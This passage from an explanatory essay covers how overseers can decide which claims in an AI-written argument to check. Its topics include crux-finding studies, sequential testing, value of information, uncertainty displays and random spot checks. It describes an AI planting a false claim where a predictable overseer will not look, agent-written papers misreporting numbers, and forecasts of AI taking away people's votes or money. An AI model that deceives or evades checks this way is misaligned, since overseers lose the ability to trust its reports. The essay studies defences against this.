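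### Why influence on the model differs from support for the conclusion

The thirteenth sentence in the binary problem steered the model to the right answer, but the answer doesn't logically depend on it. If someone deleted it from the finished solution, the conversion that follows would still prove that the number has 19 digits. A sentence like "Wait, let me check that" can also have a large effect on an answer by steering the model, even though it isn't evidence for anything.

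A calculation can be necessary for the conclusion but hardly influence the model. Once the model has chosen a plan, it may write the same calculation in almost every run, so resampling makes little difference. But if the calculation is wrong, the argument still fails.

A model can also reach its answer without using a step it wrote down. To test this, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put a mistake into one step of a model's correct reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On school mathematics, Google's Gemma-2-9B still reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake 94.5% of the time, and followed the mistake to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it followed the mistake 40.9% of the time. Someone who found one of these mistakes in the school mathematics would be right to reject the written argument,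 even though the answer was usually correct.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, changed the model's internal activity instead of its text, using tasks that chained two to six look-ups among invented names. Where the model stated one step, they replaced its internal activity with activity from a run in which that step had a different result. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, the final answer changed to match in about 77% of cases. Editing the text of the same steps changed it in about 88%. On matched cases, editing the text overstated how much the model used the steps by 11 percentage points.

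Macar and colleagues found the opposite error. Handwritten sentences that they inserted into the models' reasoning about blackmail usually had a small effect, while sentences the models had produced themselves at that point had a much larger one. Edited text can therefore make a step look either more or less influential than it is.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) likewise found that only a small share of the steps in mathematical reasoning influenced the model's answer. Jia and Mu, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, all used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so their percentages may not apply to larger ones. They also use "load-bearing" to mean that a step affects the model's answer, not that the conclusion would be overturned if the step were false.

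An overseer deciding whether to accept the filter memo should consider logical necessity and Birnbaum importance first, because they describe the argument itself. The overseer shouldn't skip a premise just because its counterfactual score is low, but a high score can still be useful because it marks a choice the AI could have made differently, such as which laboratory test to rely on.

### Whether an AI can name its own cruxes

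An overseer could avoid much of this work by asking the AI which sub-questions its conclusion depends on. A *crux* is a sub-question on which reasoners disagree and whose answer could change their conclusion. The reasoners can be separate runs of one model, since a model often reasons differently when asked the same question again.

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, compared three ways of finding a model's cruxes:

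- **In advance:** ask a model to predict which questions its forecasts will disagree on.
- **From one run:** pick one finished forecast and have a model list the factual claims that the forecast depends on.
- **From many runs:** compare every pair of forecasts and have a model list the factual questions on which the two take different sides.

The forecasts covered 59 games from an American college basketball tournament and 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Each game had nine forecasts. The model read scouting reports on both teams and had all the reports when it predicted the cruxes. Each Metaculus event had 29 or 30 forecasts, each with its own web searches. For these events, the model that predicted the cruxes had only the question.

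The same crux can be worded in many ways, so the researchers had to decide which cruxes matched. They pooled 25 cruxes named in advance with 25 found by comparing runs. A small language model scored each pair on whether settling one crux would also settle the other, and an algorithm grouped the cruxes that scored as similar. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both sources.

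This number means little without a baseline. A group with only one crux can never contain both kinds, while a large group will probably contain both by chance. The researchers therefore kept the groups fixed and shuffled the labels saying where each crux came from. With 25 cruxes of each kind, a group of *c* cruxes contains both kinds after a shuffle with probability

1 − 2 × C(25, *c*) / C(50, *c*),

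where C(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* items from *n*. That is 51% for a group of two and 95% for a group of five.

The cruxes named in advance matched less often than they would by chance. The overlap was 13.4% for the basketball games, compared with 39.2% after shuffling, and 39.9% for the Metaculus events, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. In 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events, the overlap was lower than the shuffled baseline for that game or event.

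For example, before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that a crux would be whether free throws became decisive. But one question that divided its forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. When forecasting whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, the model predicted that the airline's cash reserves would be a crux, but the questions that divided its forecasts included one about a bankruptcy risk score calculated from the airline's accounts.

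The predicted cruxes were often vaguer, but that doesn't fully explain the gap between the overlap and the baseline. When the researchers asked for more specific cruxes about the basketball games, the overlap stayed at about 17% but the baseline fell, so the overlap was 16.4 percentage points below the baseline instead of 24.7. The gap also appeared with three other models. A model was at most slightly better at predicting its own cruxes than another model's.

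Reading one finished forecast worked better than asking in advance, but still missed many cruxes. In the basketball games, the cruxes from one run covered 28.6% of those from many runs, compared with 37.8% for a random set of the same size. For the Metaculus events, one run did about as well as chance, but with only 15 events and large groups of cruxes, that test could hardly have detected worse-than-chance performance.

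These results are good evidence against relying on a model's own advance list, at least for forecasts. The models that wrote the forecasts were mostly small, and every question had two possible outcomes, so nobody knows whether the same holds for a long report or a code change. Reber and colleagues chose their matching method by its agreement with another language model and did not compare it with human judgement. They also counted every crux equally, so some of the missed ones may hardly affect the forecast. Nobody has tested whether the cruxes from many runs help a person make a better decision.

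A crux that a model names in advance can still be a sensible question about the world. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. For each question, a model proposed a sub-question that should have an answer within a 30-day period. Another AI worked out when the answer became known, and the researchers compared the average market price in the 24 hours before that time with the average in the 24 hours after. They scored the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a crux scored higher if its answer was followed by a larger change in bettors' beliefs.

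The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, while picking a random time in the same period averaged 0.007 bits. Only three models did significantly better than random. For scale, a price that moves from 50% to about 57% scores 0.016 bits, and one that moves from 50% to about 55% scores 0.007. Picking the best moment in hindsight scored 0.129 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to about 71%, but no model could be expected to reach that.

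The wording of a crux made a big difference to its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, the market question was whether any would be returned by the end of the year. One model's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and it scored 0.135 bits when they arrested two. Another model's crux was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The charges came four days after the arrests, when the market had already reacted, so that crux scored only 0.002 bits.

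Market prices also move for unrelated reasons, and Dai and colleagues could not separate those movements from the effect of a crux. They used past events, which kept them from testing the newest models. Better models tended to score higher, so today's best models may be better at choosing questions than these figures suggest.

Comparing many runs will not identify an assumption as a crux if every run makes it, even if the assumption is false. Better models may not remove this weakness. Suppose an AI wrote the filter memo thirty times and assumed each time that the filter works as well at the plant as in the laboratory. The versions might disagree about flow or the supplier, but comparing them would not reveal that assumption. Its Birnbaum importance would still be at least 0.67, because the plan fails if it is false. A different model or an engineer who knows the plant might question the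 assumption.

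## Deciding what to check first on a limited budget

The lead claim in the filter memo is necessary and has high Birnbaum importance, but checking it takes an hour and will probably find nothing wrong. A ten-minute call to the supplier has a 30% chance of turning up a problem. The overseer has to weigh how much depends on each claim and how doubtful it is against how long it takes to check.

Which claim to check first also depends on how much time the overseer has. If they can keep checking until they know whether the argument holds, the best order is the one that gets them there soonest, but if they have to stop early, the best checks are those that will most improve the decision they make at that point.

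### The quickest route to a verdict

Mathematicians call the first of these the *sequential testing problem*. Someone wants to know whether a conclusion built from several claims holds, so they check the claims one at a time, using part of a budget on each, and stop as soon as the answer is settled. The same problem arises in medical diagnosis, fault-finding in machines and database searches. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews what is known about it, including a simple rule for claims that are independent of each other.

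In a chain, where every claim must be true, the overseer can stop checking after finding one false claim. The overseer should therefore divide the time or money each check takes by the probability that the claim is *false*, and check the claims from the lowest result to the highest. If the claims are independent lines of support, finding one true claim is enough, so the overseer should divide by the probability that the claim is *true* instead.

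To see why, take two neighbouring checks in a chain, A and B. They cost *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, and the claims are true with probabilities *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> and false with probabilities *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub>. Swapping A and B makes no difference to the checks before them. It makes no difference to the later ones either, because the overseer reaches those only if A and B are both true. Only the cost of the pair changes. If A goes first, B needs checking only when A is true, so the expected cost is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>A</sub>*c*<sub>B</sub>. If B goes first, it is *c*<sub>B</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>*c*<sub>A</sub>. A should therefore go first if

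*c*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>A</sub>*c*<sub>B</sub> < *c*<sub>B</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>*c*<sub>A</sub>,

which rearranges to

*c*<sub>A</sub> / *q*<sub>A</sub> < *c*<sub>B</sub> / *q*<sub>B</sub>.

Any order that breaks the rule has at least one pair of adjacent claims in the wrong order, and swapping them saves time. For independent lines of support, the proof is the same with true and false exchanged.

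For the two supports of P3 (supply) in the memo, the ratios are 10 / 0.70 ≈ 14 for P3a (the supplier) and 30 / 0.60 = 50 for P3b (the old stock), so P3a goes first. The overseer needs to check the stock only if the supplier turns out to be late, which makes the expected time 10 + 0.30 × 30 = 19 minutes. Starting with the stock would take 34 minutes on average.

The overseer can now treat P3 as a single check that takes 19 minutes and has a 12% chance of finding that supply fails.

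| Claim | Expected time | Probability false | Time ÷ probability false |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 (flow) | 20 minutes | 20% | 100 |
| P3 (supply) | 19 minutes | 12% | about 158 |
| P1 (lead removal) | 60 minutes | 5% | 1,200 |

The best order is P2, P3, P1, with an expected time of

20 + 0.80 × 19 + 0.80 × 0.88 × 60 ≈ 77.4 minutes.

Checking in the order P1, P2, P3 would take 93.4 minutes on average, and checking all four basic claims regardless of the results would take 120. The time saved comes from memos that fail early. When every claim is true, the best order still takes 90 minutes, because the overseer must confirm P2, P3a and P1.

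A different rule applies if the overseer already knows that the conclusion is false. Suppose the plant has switched to the new filter, lead levels have risen, and exactly one claim in the chain is false. The overseer should divide the cost of checking each claim by the probability that it is the false one, and start with the claim that has the lowest result. The last check is unnecessary, since if all the other claims pass, the remaining one must be false.

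### Where the rule stops working

Ünlüyurt reports that sorting the innermost group first and then working outwards is optimal for arguments with one or two levels. The memo has two levels, a chain and a pair of independent supports inside it, so this method finds the best possible order. The memo would have three levels if the old stock had to be both large enough and still in good condition, because P3b would then be a small chain of its own.

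An exact method exists for three-level arguments in the special case where every claim takes the same effort to check and has the same probability of being true. In deeper arguments, the result of one check can make it better to switch to another group before finishing the current one. One published paper claimed that finishing each group in turn was optimal at any depth, but later work showed that the resulting order can be arbitrarily bad.

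For some other arguments, too, the overseer can work out exactly which claim to check first. Suppose a conclusion needs at least two of three studies to be right. The overseer ranks the studies from lowest to highest by the cost of checking each one divided by the probability that it is right, then ranks them again using the probability that it is wrong. At least one study will be among the first two in both rankings, and checking any such study first is optimal.

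Dependence between claims can change the best order for checking them. If the old stock were sufficient only when the supplier also delivered on time, checking P3a would settle the supply question in ten minutes, with a 30% chance of finding a failure. The ratio for P3 would drop from 158 to 33, and supply would move ahead of flow. If claims can depend on each other in any way, finding the best order is NP-complete even for a plain chain, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. However, a fast method can find an order whose expected checking time is at most four times the minimum.

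*A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems* (Happach, Hellerstein and Lidbetter, 2021) proves a similar guarantee for independent claims in arguments of any depth. Its method finds a fixed order of checks whose expected effort is at most eight times that of the best fixed order. But choosing each check based on earlier results can sometimes work far better than following any fixed order.

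Zong, Lehtonen and Rintanen (2026), in *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation*, give a small example of choosing in this way. A conclusion holds if at least one of A, B and C is true and, in case A is true, D is true as well. Each claim has an even chance of being true. Checking C costs 10 and checking any other claim costs 1. The overseer should start with A. If A is true, only D matters. If A is false, the overseer should check B, and then C only if B is false too. The expected cost is

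1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.5.

Checking C before B would raise it to 6.75.

Zong and colleagues prove that the general problem, which allows any logical structure and any dependence between claims, is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the ways a logical formula can be true. But an argument that a person has to check in an afternoon is usually small. Twelve claims, each true, false or unchecked, have only 3<sup>12</sup> = 531,441 possible combinations, which a computer can work through quickly. Poor estimates are therefore probably a bigger problem for an overseer than slow computation.

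Some checks have to wait for others. For example, someone must obtain the laboratory report before judging its method. For a chain, the best order is easy to find if these restrictions branch like a tree, but the problem is NP-complete if they can take any form. Checks can also take less effort when done together, as when someone asks the supplier for its delivery records and stock list in one message.

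The rule also assumes that a check always gives the right answer. If checks can be wrong, the overseer can finish all of them and still reach the wrong verdict. Ünlüyurt describes three ways researchers have handled this: adding a penalty for wrong verdicts, capping the probability of a wrong verdict, or looking for the checks that make a correct verdict most likely within a fixed budget. The third is closest to the situation of someone who has half an hour to decide whether to approve a memo.

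### What a check is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain in the quality of a decision from learning whether a claim is true. For a claim *X*, it is

value of checking *X* = E[payoff of the best decision after checking *X*] − payoff of the best decision now,

where E means the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A check has value only if at least one of its results would change what the overseer does.

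Suppose that accepting a sound memo brings the water company a gain of 10, accepting an unsound one brings a loss of 30, and rejecting it brings 0. The company should then accept only if the conclusion is at least 75% likely to be true. At the memo's 67%, acceptance has an expected payoff of

0.669 × 10 − 0.331 × 30 ≈ −3.2,

so without any checks the company should reject the memo and get 0.

If the overseer confirms P2, the probability of the conclusion rises to 83.6%. Accepting the memo is then worth 0.836 × 10 − 0.164 × 30 = 3.44. There is an 80% chance that the check confirms P2, and if P2 is false, the company rejects the memo as it would have done anyway. Checking P2 is therefore worth 0.80 × 3.44 ≈ 2.75. If one unit is $1,000, that is $2,750 for twenty minutes' work.

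| Checks | Time | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P1 (lead removal) | 60 minutes | 0 |
| P2 (flow) | 20 minutes | 2.75 |
| P3a (supplier) | 10 minutes | 0.28 |
| P3b (old stock) | 30 minutes | 0.24 |
| P2 and P3a | 30 minutes | 4.48 |
| P1 and P2 | 80 minutes | 3.95 |
| All four | 120 minutes | 6.69 |

Checking P1 alone is worth nothing, even though the conclusion can't hold without it. If P1 is false, the company rejects the memo. If P1 is true, the probability of the conclusion rises only from 67% to 70%, still below 75%, so the company rejects the memo either way.

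The supplier check is worth only 0.28 alone, but checking P2 and P3a together is worth 4.48, much more than the sum of their separate values. If both are true, the conclusion depends only on P1 and is 95% likely, which makes acceptance worth 8. There is a 56% chance that both are true, and 0.56 × 8 = 4.48. The two checks take exactly half an hour together, so they are the best choice for that budget. Checking P1 is also worth more in combination, since it adds 1.20 to the value of checking P2.

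An overseer who valued checks one at a time could therefore stop too soon. Suppose the loss from a bad filter were 90 instead of 30, so that the company had to be 90% sure. No single check could raise the conclusion's probability above 90%, so each would have a value of zero, and the overseer would check nothing. But checking P2 and P3a together would be worth 2.80. When there are only a few claims, the overseer can avoid this mistake by valuing every combination that fits the budget.

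The values would change again if the loss were only 10. The company would accept the memo unchecked, so a check would be useful only if it could reveal a reason to reject. Checking P1 would be worth 0.50, because finding the lead claim false would stop a bad switch. Checking P3b would be worth nothing, because even with too little old stock, the conclusion would still be more likely than not.

Unreliable checking reduces all of these values. Suppose the overseer always recognises a true flow claim but misses one false claim in five. The company would then accept some plans in which the filter can't cope with the flow, and the value of checking P2 would fall from 2.75 to 1.55.

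### Asking forecasters which questions matter

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find valuable questions by interviewing people. The main question in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then named earlier events that would change it substantially. A *conditional tree* is a diagram that shows such events and how much each would raise or lower the probability of the final outcome.

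The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight skilled forecasters, most of them official superforecasters, estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the expected change in belief rather than the expected gain in a decision. By their measure, checking P1 in the filter memo would have some value, because confirming it raises the probability from 67% to 70%.

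They compared 13 of these questions with ten popular questions about AI, mostly from public forecasting websites. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty. Among questions with later dates, those from the interviews were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

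The evidence is thin, since only seven of the eight forecasters rated the comparison questions and they spent a minute or less on each forecast. One forecaster also had a large effect on the top score for 2030, which went to a question about AI systems stopping many people from voting, travelling or using their money. This forecaster gave that event a probability of only 0.5%, but said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference between any two individual questions. It is also unsurprising that questions designed to be informative about extinction did better than popular forecasting questions, which people don't choose for that purpose.

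A question's value also depended on who was answering. For a small group of experts worried about AI, the most informative question was whether the world will lack a safe and highly capable AI system in 2070. It scored almost 15% of the maximum possible for them, but only 0.4% for the more sceptical superforecasters. Two overseers with different background beliefs could similarly have good reason to check different claims in the same memo.

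Small changes in wording can matter too. The worried experts thought extinction more likely if AI systems took away people's votes or money on a large scale. In another study with many of the same people, the worried participants thought it *less* likely if AI caused a series of deadly or destructive incidents, mainly because governments might respond. The Forecasting Research Institute suggested that the difference in wording might explain the opposite results, but warned that only four to six experts answered each question.

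The method needed more than twenty hour-long interviews, followed by weeks or months of writing questions and collecting forecasts. That might be reasonable for a national policy on AI, but it would be far too much work for a filter memo. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews and using language models for some of the work. The finding that models are poor at predicting their own cruxes is a reason to be cautious about using them this way.

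### Showing people the AI's own doubts

These calculations all require a probability that each claim is false. The obvious source is the AI that wrote the argument, and an interface can show the AI's confidence beside each step so that people know which steps to check.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested such displays with 192 people who had no medical occupation. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of an AI response that was right for four questions and wrong for the other four. They could follow links in the response or search the web before answering. The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four versions:

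- no information about uncertainty
- one uncertainty score for the whole response
- a separate score for each reasoning step, shown on a map of the claims for and against the answer
- shading on individual words, with darker red for words the model was less sure of.

People who saw scores for each step checked less themselves. They followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Shading on words made people agree with the AI 73% of the time instead of 67%.

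None of the displays made people's answers significantly more accurate. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, and highest in the group that saw no uncertainty.

The step scores may still have helped people focus some of their checking on wrong answers. People who saw the scores searched the web on 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and 16% when it was right. Without any uncertainty display, the difference was not significant. So the searches they gave up seem to have been mostly on correct answers. That would be a success if the aim were to save time, but it didn't help them get more questions right.

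Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores were part of the problem, because models often give high confidence scores to wrong answers. The study also can't separate the effect of detail from other differences between the versions. The word scores came from the model's internal probabilities, while the researchers asked the model to state the others, and each version had its own visual design. An organisation that wants to add step scores to a review tool would need to test whether its reviewers catch more errors, because fewer searches could mean that reviewers are choosing better what to check or that they are trusting the model too much.

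*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports better results from a visual task. In 1,800 trials, 120 people reviewed an AI's labels on images for self-driving cars. A coloured cue showed where the model was unsure of a label's position, and the researchers conclude that such cues can improve the review. This may be because a reviewer can check the edge of a car by looking at the picture, while checking a medical claim takes outside research.

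### Sorting numbers automatically

People can use a program to compare an AI's claims with the records of its work, instead of asking the AI how sure it is. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) built such a program to check numbers in research papers written by AI agents. The papers came from a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted fifteen open research problems, and the agents' result files were public.

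To see what kinds of error to expect, the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 211 were real claims about results, and 53 of those lacked proper support. In 47 of the 53, the number appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. For example, an agent might report a standard deviation as an average, or one run's result as the average of several. After adjusting for how they picked the sample, the researchers estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed this way.

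Searching the agent's files for a number is a nearly useless way to check it, because 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers passed. In one paper, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was an experiment setting, not the result the sentence described.

Besides comparing values, the program checks whether the words around a number in the paper match the labels around the same number in the files. It then repeats the test with up to ten decoys, each the same claim with a slightly different number, and certifies the claim only if the real number matches better than every decoy. Human labellers judged that 78 of the 85 certified numbers (92%) could be traced to the right result.

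However, it certified only 23% of the claims. In the held-out test sample, about 57% of the uncertified numbers were traceable, so someone who treated every uncertified number as false would be wrong more often than right.

An overseer can still use the results to decide what to check first. In the final test, about 8% of certified numbers lacked support, compared with about 43% of uncertified ones. If an overseer uses those figures as the probabilities of error in a chain, then under the ordering rule they should check an uncertified number before a certified one unless checking it takes more than five times as long. But the figures come from particular agents and one benchmark. The program certified an average of 76% of the numbers from one OpenAI agent, but between 8% and 17% of those from seven of the others.

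A language model given the same evidence recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, compared with the program's 49%. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the program accepted 7. On claims that the researchers had not used to tune any method, both accepted 52 numbers, 51 of them traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore suggest letting the program certify what it can, using a language model to sort the rest, and having people make the final decision on those. Certification shows only that the paper reports the agent's records correctly, so a certified number could still come from a badly designed experiment.

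### Choosing which solutions people label

Developers faced a version of this problem when they began paying people to check AI reasoning step by step. They wanted to use these judgments to train a second model, called a *process reward model*, to estimate whether each step of a solution was correct.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 labels on the individual steps of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. They preferred to label solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because solutions with obvious mistakes would have taught the model little. The model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each solution of this kind, so a human label was sure to correct it. Labellers stopped at the first error, which reduced the work per solution.

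Lightman and colleagues estimated that this kind of selection makes each label 2.6 times as useful as labelling solutions at random. The estimate comes from a simulation in which a large reward model replaced the human labellers and provided labels to train smaller reward models, because repeating the full human exercise would have cost too much. They also tried using new labels, as they came in, to retrain the model that picked the solutions, but the process was unstable and brought no improvement.

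Their method depends on an answer key, which showed them when a convincing solution was wrong. Nobody has a key for the filter memo. Later methods need less outside information. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave one reward model several outputs that each scored every step. They sent a solution for labelling if, at any step up to the first apparent error, the scores disagreed or were close to undecided. With half the labels, their model did as well as one trained on all of them. The labeller was another AI model, so this saved computation rather than human time.

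*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek labelled mathematical proofs to train a model that writes them. At first, an AI verifier examined each new proof several times and listed possible problems for human experts to review. The team noticed that judging whether a reported problem is real is easier than finding problems from scratch. They then had AI judge the reported problems too, generating several assessments of each and taking a majority vote. A proof got a low score if the vote confirmed enough of the problems, and full marks if it confirmed none. Unclear cases went to experts or were thrown away. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling, and the team's spot checks found that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

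These projects chose the examples that would teach a model the most, whereas an overseer wants to know whether one particular argument is sound. But DeepSeek's division of work would suit an overseer too. An AI can examine every claim many times and report possible problems, and a person can spend their time judging the reports that are hard to settle. A mistake that the AI misses every time would never reach the person.

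### When the estimates are wrong

The order of checks in the filter memo stays right even if the estimates are fairly far off. The overseer estimates that P1 has a 5% chance of being false, and P1 should stay last unless the true chance is above 38%. A smaller error would change the order of P2 and P3. If P2 were 90% likely to be true instead of 80%, P3 should go first, but an overseer who kept the old order would spend only half a minute more on average. In a chain, putting two neighbouring checks in the wrong order adds little time on average when their ratios are close, which is also when the mistake is easiest to make.

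Larger mistakes can waste much of the budget. Databases use the same rule to decide which filter to apply first when a search has several conditions, often with only a rough estimate of how many records will pass each filter. *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule* (Alyoubi, Helmer and Wood, 2015) gives the example of searching a company's emails for three pieces of text, one of which could match anywhere from 3% to 68% of the emails. No single order is best across the whole range.

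They look instead for the order with the smallest worst-case *regret*, the extra cost compared with the best order given the true figures. Finding this order is NP-hard in general, but their shortcut found it in this example. Applying the usual rule to the midpoint of each range gave an order with 44% higher worst-case regret. An overseer with only rough estimates could do something similar by trying the high and low ends of each range and avoiding any order that does very badly in any of these cases.

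Changing the probability estimates affects a check's value much more than its place in the order. If P1 were 85% likely to be true instead of 95%, confirming P2 would raise the conclusion's probability only to 74.8%, just short of the 75% the company needs. The value of checking P2 alone would drop from 2.75 to zero. Checking P2 and P3a together would still be worth 2.24, half as much as before.

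The estimate for P1 matters most when the overseer has only half an hour. The best use of that time is to check P2 and P3a and accept the memo if both are true. This leaves P1, the claim about lead, unchecked, so the decision depends entirely on the 95% estimate for it. If the true probability were 75%, accepting the memo would bring no expected gain, and at 70% it would bring an expected loss of 2. An AI that anticipated the checks could also put its weakest claim where the overseer was least likely to look. Before accepting, the overseer should find out where the 95% came from. If the only source is the AI's own confidence, the company should spend the extra hour reading the laboratory report, or reject the filter.

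## Random spot checks and how many are enough

The best half-hour plan for checking the filter memo left the claim about lead unchecked. An AI that knew the plan could make that claim false, and the overseer would find nothing wrong and approve the filter.

Ordering checks by how doubtful each claim is and how much effort it takes to check works well against honest mistakes, because where they occur doesn't depend on the rule. But an author who wants to deceive can work out which claims a predictable rule will skip, however good the estimates behind it, and put the error there. The overseer can prevent this by choosing claims at random after the argument is final, so that even an author who knows the method can't predict which claims will be checked.

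### One planted error in a chain

Suppose a chain has *n* claims, the author has made exactly one of them false, and the overseer has time to check *k*. The false claim looks as plausible as the rest.

If the overseer picks *k* of the *n* claims at random, each has a *k*/*n* chance of being checked. The chance of catching the error is therefore *k*/*n* wherever the author put it. With 40 claims and 4 checks, that is 10%.

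No other rule can guarantee more. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that a rule checks claim *i*. The rule allows at most *k* checks, so

*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>n</sub> ≤ *k*.

If an overseer can check at most *k* of *n* claims, the average probability that a claim is checked is at most *k*/*n*. At least one claim therefore has a probability no higher than *k*/*n*, and an author who knows the rule for choosing checks can put the error there. For example, a rule that always checks the same four of 40 claims never checks the other 36. Using earlier results to choose the next check doesn't help either, because every check passes until the overseer reaches the error.

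Choosing claims at random raises the guaranteed chance of catching the error from zero to 10%, but checking a long chain still takes a lot of work. A 95% chance would require checking 38 of the 40 claims. The author can also lower this chance by adding more true claims to the chain.

When checks take different amounts of time, the overseer can choose at random between sets of checks that fit in the time available. Suppose the overseer of the filter memo has an hour. The lead check, which means reading the laboratory report, takes the whole hour, and the other three checks together also take an hour. The overseer could toss a coin and do the lead check if it lands heads, or check flow, the supplier and the old stock if it lands tails. Whichever of P1, P2 and P3 is false, the overseer then has a 50% chance of finding out. No other way of choosing guarantees a better chance, because the overseer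 can't check both lead and flow within the hour. With only half an hour, the overseer couldn't finish the lead check, so random choice would give no chance of catching a false lead claim.

Random checks work better against an author who deceives repeatedly. If someone plants one error in each of 22 arguments, and the overseer has a 10% chance of catching each, the chance that all 22 errors get through is about 10%. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes spot checks on companies that train and run AI models for clients. It makes a similar point about deterrence, which is that a company that cheats has to do so before learning which parts of its work, or how many, the client will check. Random checks are less reassuring when one accepted falsehood would do lasting harm.

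Random checks are unlikely to find a few errors in a very large object unless there are very many checks. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) considers a compressed language model with about 27 million blocks in its file, where an attacker has altered 100 of them. To have a 95% chance of hitting at least one altered block, a verifier needs at least 260,000 random checks, and about 810,000 are enough. The number needed grows with the ratio of total blocks to altered blocks. If only one block is altered, the verifier has to recompute nearly the whole file for the same chance of finding it.

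### Arguments that survive a few errors

The number of checks can be much smaller if a wrong conclusion requires many false claims. In a *robust argument*, the conclusion survives errors in any small fraction of the claims. If that fraction is *ε*, a wrong conclusion means that more than *ε* of the claims are false. Each random check then has a probability below 1 − *ε* of landing on a true one, so the probability that *k* checks all miss is at most

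(1 − *ε*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If *ε* is 5%, 59 checks are enough for a 95% chance of detection, since 0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 0.048. The formula doesn't include the argument's length, so 59 checks are enough whether it has a thousand claims or a million. The same calculation gives the sample sizes for comprehension audits.

| Share of claims that must be false | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
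|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 |

For example, suppose an AI reads 1,000 customer complaints, labels 700 of them as about late delivery, and concludes that most complaints are about late delivery. If that conclusion were false, 500 or fewer would be about late delivery, so at least 200 of the labels would be wrong. A random sample of 14 of the 1,000 complaints would then include at least one wrong label more than 95% of the time.

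The sample should come only from claims that the conclusion depends on. If it were also drawn from 9,000 irrelevant messages that the AI had labelled correctly, the same 200 errors would be 2% of the labels, and the overseer would need 149 checks instead of 14. An argument map can show which claims to leave out.

*SciCheck* (2026) tests the formula on partly faked records of training runs for AI models. The verifier draws ten segments of a run at random, recomputes them and compares the results with the record. The formula predicts that at most 35% of the runs will pass if a tenth of the segments are fake, 3% if three tenths are, and 0.1% if half are. The measured pass rates were 31–49%, 2–4% and zero.

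The 49% came from one type of neural network, for which 22 of 45 faked runs passed. In 21 of the 22, none of the ten draws landed on a fake segment. That should have happened in about 30% of the runs but happened in 47%, so the verifier was mostly unlucky. In the remaining run, a draw landed on a fake segment, but the forger had really computed the first 35 of the segment's 50 steps, and the result was close enough to pass. The formula assumes that a check always exposes a false claim it lands on, but a lenient check may not.

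### Which arguments are robust

A single false claim about lead or flow overturns the filter memo, so the memo is not robust. The same is true of any chain. A count, an average or a majority vote over many separate judgments can be robust if the result isn't close.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) suggest in *How to Avoid Debate* that redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust. They also argue that a conclusion based on human judgments ought to be robust, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right wouldn't mean much.

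Both points are reasonable when mistakes are scattered. Redundancy does less against deliberate errors. Suppose three people answer each of 40 questions in a chain, and the majority decides each one. Two false answers on the same question, only 1.7% of the 120 answers, still overturn the conclusion. To be robust, the argument needs other ways to reach its conclusion, so that it still holds when one claim fails completely. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough.

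### Turning spot checks into a protocol

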